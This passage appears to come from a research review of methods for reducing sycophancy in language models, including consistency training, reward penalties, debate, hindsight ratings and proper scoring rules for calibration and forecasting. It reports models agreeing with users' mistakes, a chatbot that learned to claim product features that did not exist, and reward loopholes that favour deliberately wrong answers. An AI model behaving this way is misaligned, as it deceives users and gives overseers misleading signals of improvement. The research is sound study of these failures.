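A model's responses to any one question are independent random samples, so they meet the independence condition of Condorcet's theorem, but they may not meet the competence condition. Suppose 60% of a model's responses correctly say that a ping-pong game goes to 11, and the rest say 21. The majority of a large sample is then almost always right, and training pushes the share of correct responses towards 100%. If that share starts at 40% instead, the majority is almost always wrong, and training pushes it towards zero.

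*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had nearly all its majority answers wrong on problems from a hard mathematics competition. During training, the share of responses that gave the most common answer rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so a developer who tracked only that share would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

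Collecting more responses per question makes the vote more stable but cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead proposes giving more weight to responses that pass a check by an outside tool. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that most such remedies treat a wrong majority as a fixed problem, even though it gets worse as training continues.

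### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

Consistency training requires someone to decide which parts of a prompt should not affect the answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions at Google DeepMind. In one, the model first answers a plain multiple-choice question. The researchers then add a remark from the user favoring a wrong option, and fine-tune the model to give its original response anyway.

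The second version works on the model's internal activations. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into the run that included the user's remark. The model then avoided the user's suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When the model was instead trained to produce similar activations by itself, it avoided the suggestion 64% of the time.

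The table shows how often three models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The DPO runs used the model's answer to the plain question as the preferred response and its answer after the user's suggestion as the rejected one.

| Model | Before training | Same output | Same activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
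| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

For these models, both versions of consistency training changed accuracy on the plain questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. The target responses have to come from the model itself. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed users' wrong suggestions more often.

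Consistency training is easy to run because nobody has to know the right answer, but for the same reason it preserves the model's mistakes. A model that incorrectly answers that a game is played to 21 points would learn to keep giving that answer even when a user correctly suggests 11. In these experiments the user's suggestion was always wrong, so the results do not show whether the models also began to ignore correct suggestions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to ignore too much.

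### A penalty for agreeing with a mistake

If the developer knows that the user is wrong, the reward itself can be corrected. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than its reference model. They subtract an amount λ from the score of every answer that agrees with the mistaken user:

λ = β ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ and M₀ are again the average weights, e^(r/β), of the agreeing and the correcting answers. If M₁ is no larger than M₀, training would not increase agreement, and λ is zero. Otherwise, subtracting λ from the reward of each agreeing answer multiplies its weight by e^(−λ/β), which equals M₀/M₁. This makes the two averages equal, so training leaves the agreement rate unchanged.

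In the example where 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, that answer scores ln(55/45), or 0.20, above the correction. M₁/M₀ is then e^(0.20/β), so λ is 0.20 whatever the value of β. With this penalty, the model still agrees with the mistake 30% of the time, as it did before training. At β = 0.1, ordinary training would raise that rate to 76%, while a penalty of about 0.41 would lower it to 5%.

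The penalty λ depends on β when answers vary in quality. In the earlier case with a few unusually good corrections, λ is 0.94 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.1, where training already reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet their condition, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. It still learns, for instance, to prefer tactful answers to clumsy ones. But they have not tried the penalty in training, and it requires a list of prompts on which the user is wrong and a reliable detector of agreement, both of which are hard to get. If the detector missed implied agreement, training could teach the model to imply agreement rather than state it.

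Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a related penalty. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its output from the reward. For each of 300 poems, the user said they liked or disliked the poem, a chatbot wrote up to 32 comments on it, and the reward model selected one. Choosing among more comments made the selected one depend more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty.

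This experiment used selection and did not train the chatbot. Because poems have no correct review, it shows that the comments became less deferential, but not that they became more accurate. The method needs access to the inside of the reward model, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. A penalty that applies whether or not the user is wrong may also discourage justified agreement, as Fein and colleagues' similar correction did.

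### Written principles and debate

A developer can replace human raters with a language model that compares answers against written principles. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It costs far less than human rating. Shapira and colleagues, who trace sycophancy to human raters' preferences, see their results as support for this approach.

But principles can reintroduce approval as the standard, as they did when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on rubrics that defined supportiveness as validating the user's views. A principle that favours truth can help, as it did with Sharma and colleagues' preference model, but only when the judging model can identify the true answer.

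Debate is meant to help a judge who does not know the right answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models argue for different answers while a judge picks the winner, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges had to answer a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. Language model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time without one.

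Having an opposing debater seems to help, since people became worse at catching mistakes in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where one model argued alone. But Khan and colleagues' judges also saw which quotations actually came from the story, so they had some outside evidence. Debate requires several long responses per question, and it still rewards whatever convinces the judge. If both debaters share a misconception, neither will point it out.

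### Ratings after the outcome is known

People who follow bad advice often find out later that it was bad. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delayed the rating until then. Its main experiment used a shopping chatbot. The customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which products have it. Customers giving immediate feedback rate the conversation as soon as it ends, while those giving hindsight feedback first learn whether the product they bought has the feature.

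A larger language model played the customers and simulated what happened after each purchase. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so the chatbot could gain nothing by overselling a product, even if the simulation was imperfect.

As the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained chatbots. The researchers scored each decision −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

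| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing, but they liked it as much as the other one until they saw the outcome. A developer comparing the two on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

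Training on hindsight also seemed to carry over to other subjects. On one test of sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the chatbot trained with hindsight scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the untrained model and 0.700 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

A language model produced the ratings used in training, and people took part only in the final comparison. Hindsight was also incomplete in the human study because customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have complained if a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The outcome of a purchase in a shop is clear within days and has an obvious cause, but career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and by then many other events will have affected the outcome.

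### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer immediately by comparing it with a known solution or running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), this method raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of mathematics problems from 56.1% to 72.9%.

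This reward does not depend on any rater's opinion. Shapira and colleagues argue that if it favours agreement with a mistaken user, the fault lies in how the developer specified the check. The two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward had this kind of fault.

The benefit may also be limited to the subject the model was trained on. When Damani and colleagues trained the same model on questions about sets of short documents, its accuracy on those questions rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its accuracy on six other tests rose only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

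A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing, because admitting doubt gets no reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) adds that this kind of training can leave most of a model's probability on a single output, so checking answers against the truth does not by itself restore the variety that approval training removes.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Guessing stops being harmful if the model also says how likely it is to be right, provided that the reward makes honesty the best policy. A proper scoring rule does this. The best known is the Brier score:

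Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the answer is right (or the event happens) and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 70%, the expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

Saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible value. Saying 50% or 90% gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. The distance between q and o has to be squared, because with the plain distance the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the best policy would be to claim certainty every time.

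The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores a perfect 0, which beats an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for being right:

reward = o − (q − o)²

An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. When p is 0.7, the honest attempt scores 0.49 and the deliberate error scores 0, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its real confidence. Some proper scoring rules do not have this effect. Under the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would score −0.19 on average, and the deliberate error would again be better.

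Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards on the document questions, some of which lacked the necessary documents. Accuracy was almost the same, 63.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the combined one. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the combined one. A model with 63% accuracy that claimed near certainty every time would have an error of about 0.37.

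On the six other tests, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.21 with the combined reward. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. Its responses were also about 2.7 times as long, because it reasoned about its uncertainty before stating it. Without that step, responses were only slightly longer than with the right-or-wrong reward, and calibration error on the document questions was 0.09.

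### Learning from events that have since happened

Scoring rules also work for questions that nobody can answer yet, if the developer waits for the outcome. To avoid the wait, researchers use past events and show the model only information from before each outcome.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news. On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. The events happened 28.5% of the time, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's advantage over that forecaster. Calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057.

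The researchers left out the KL penalty because it would have penalized forecasts for differing from the reference model's. They also tried four other proper scoring rules. Under all five rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true beliefs, but the trained models differed. The logarithmic rule gave the best calibration, and a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50% gave the worst results overall. Most of these comparisons use a single training run for each rule.

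A routine training step can distort the incentive. Many developers use GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this division can change which forecast is rewarded most, because the spread may depend on which outcome occurred. Suppose the true probabilities of two outcomes are 70% and 30%, and rewards vary twice as much when the first one happens. Dividing by the spread halves the first outcome's relative weight, so training pulls the forecast for that outcome towards 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 54%.

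Ye and colleagues left out the division and trained a model to search the news itself and then forecast each event at several dates beforehand. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and its Brier score, summed over each event's possible outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Restoring the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

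*Do Your Own Research* (2026) used more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Training improved a small model's calibration by 30% to 40%. The model scored only marginally better than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better), but at about 5% of the running cost. Its lead over the larger models was widest on questions where the betting crowd was undecided. Unlike a reward based on the crowd's opinion, a reward based on outcomes can teach a model something the crowd does not know.

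The drawbacks are mostly practical. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that outcomes arrive late and that a model may have already seen past outcomes in its training text. A single outcome can also reward bad reasoning. When an event with a 10% chance happens, a model that confidently predicted it scores better than one that correctly gave it a 10% chance, and this effect averages out only over many events.

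### What laboratories publish about sycophancy

Published sycophancy figures are hard to compare because they depend so much on the test. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, did not pick the user's wrong suggestion on 89.2% of exam questions. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded full replies to messages written to invite agreement. Across 14 models from several companies, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A model could do well on the exam questions and still often agree inappropriately with a user who seems closed to disagreement.

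Irpan and colleagues favour consistency training partly because developers don't have to maintain a separate set of correct responses, which goes out of date. Bhattacharjee and colleagues advise developers to look for the kinds of claim where raters reward unwarranted agreement, and to rebalance the data before training. They also suggest withholding a user's profile, or summarising it differently, when a question calls for correction. Tests before release, which OpenAI promised after its GPT-4o rollback, can stop a bad model from reaching users, but they don't change what its training rewards.

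### Claims that nobody can check

Some claims cannot be checked against outside information. Besides disputed and unverifiable claims, the Meta grader has a separate label for claims that rest on faith or moral values. A developer has no reference answers for these, and cannot apply the agreement penalty without first deciding that the user is wrong.

Claims about contested history can be partly checked. Documents can show when two countries signed a treaty, but often not whether the treaty was the main cause of a later war. Personal advice can be checked only against the outcome of the choice the person made. Someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice can later report being happy or unhappy, but nobody can know how staying would have turned out. No later event could settle a question of value, such as whether loyalty to a friend matters more than honesty.

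Consistency training still applies in all these cases. It can teach a model to give the same account of a war to users on both sides, though not which account to give. Without it, little counteracts the raters' preference for agreement, which is strong on some of these claims. For contested moral and interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer won by 19.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 14.7 in HH-RLHF, but by only 3.3 in Community Alignment.
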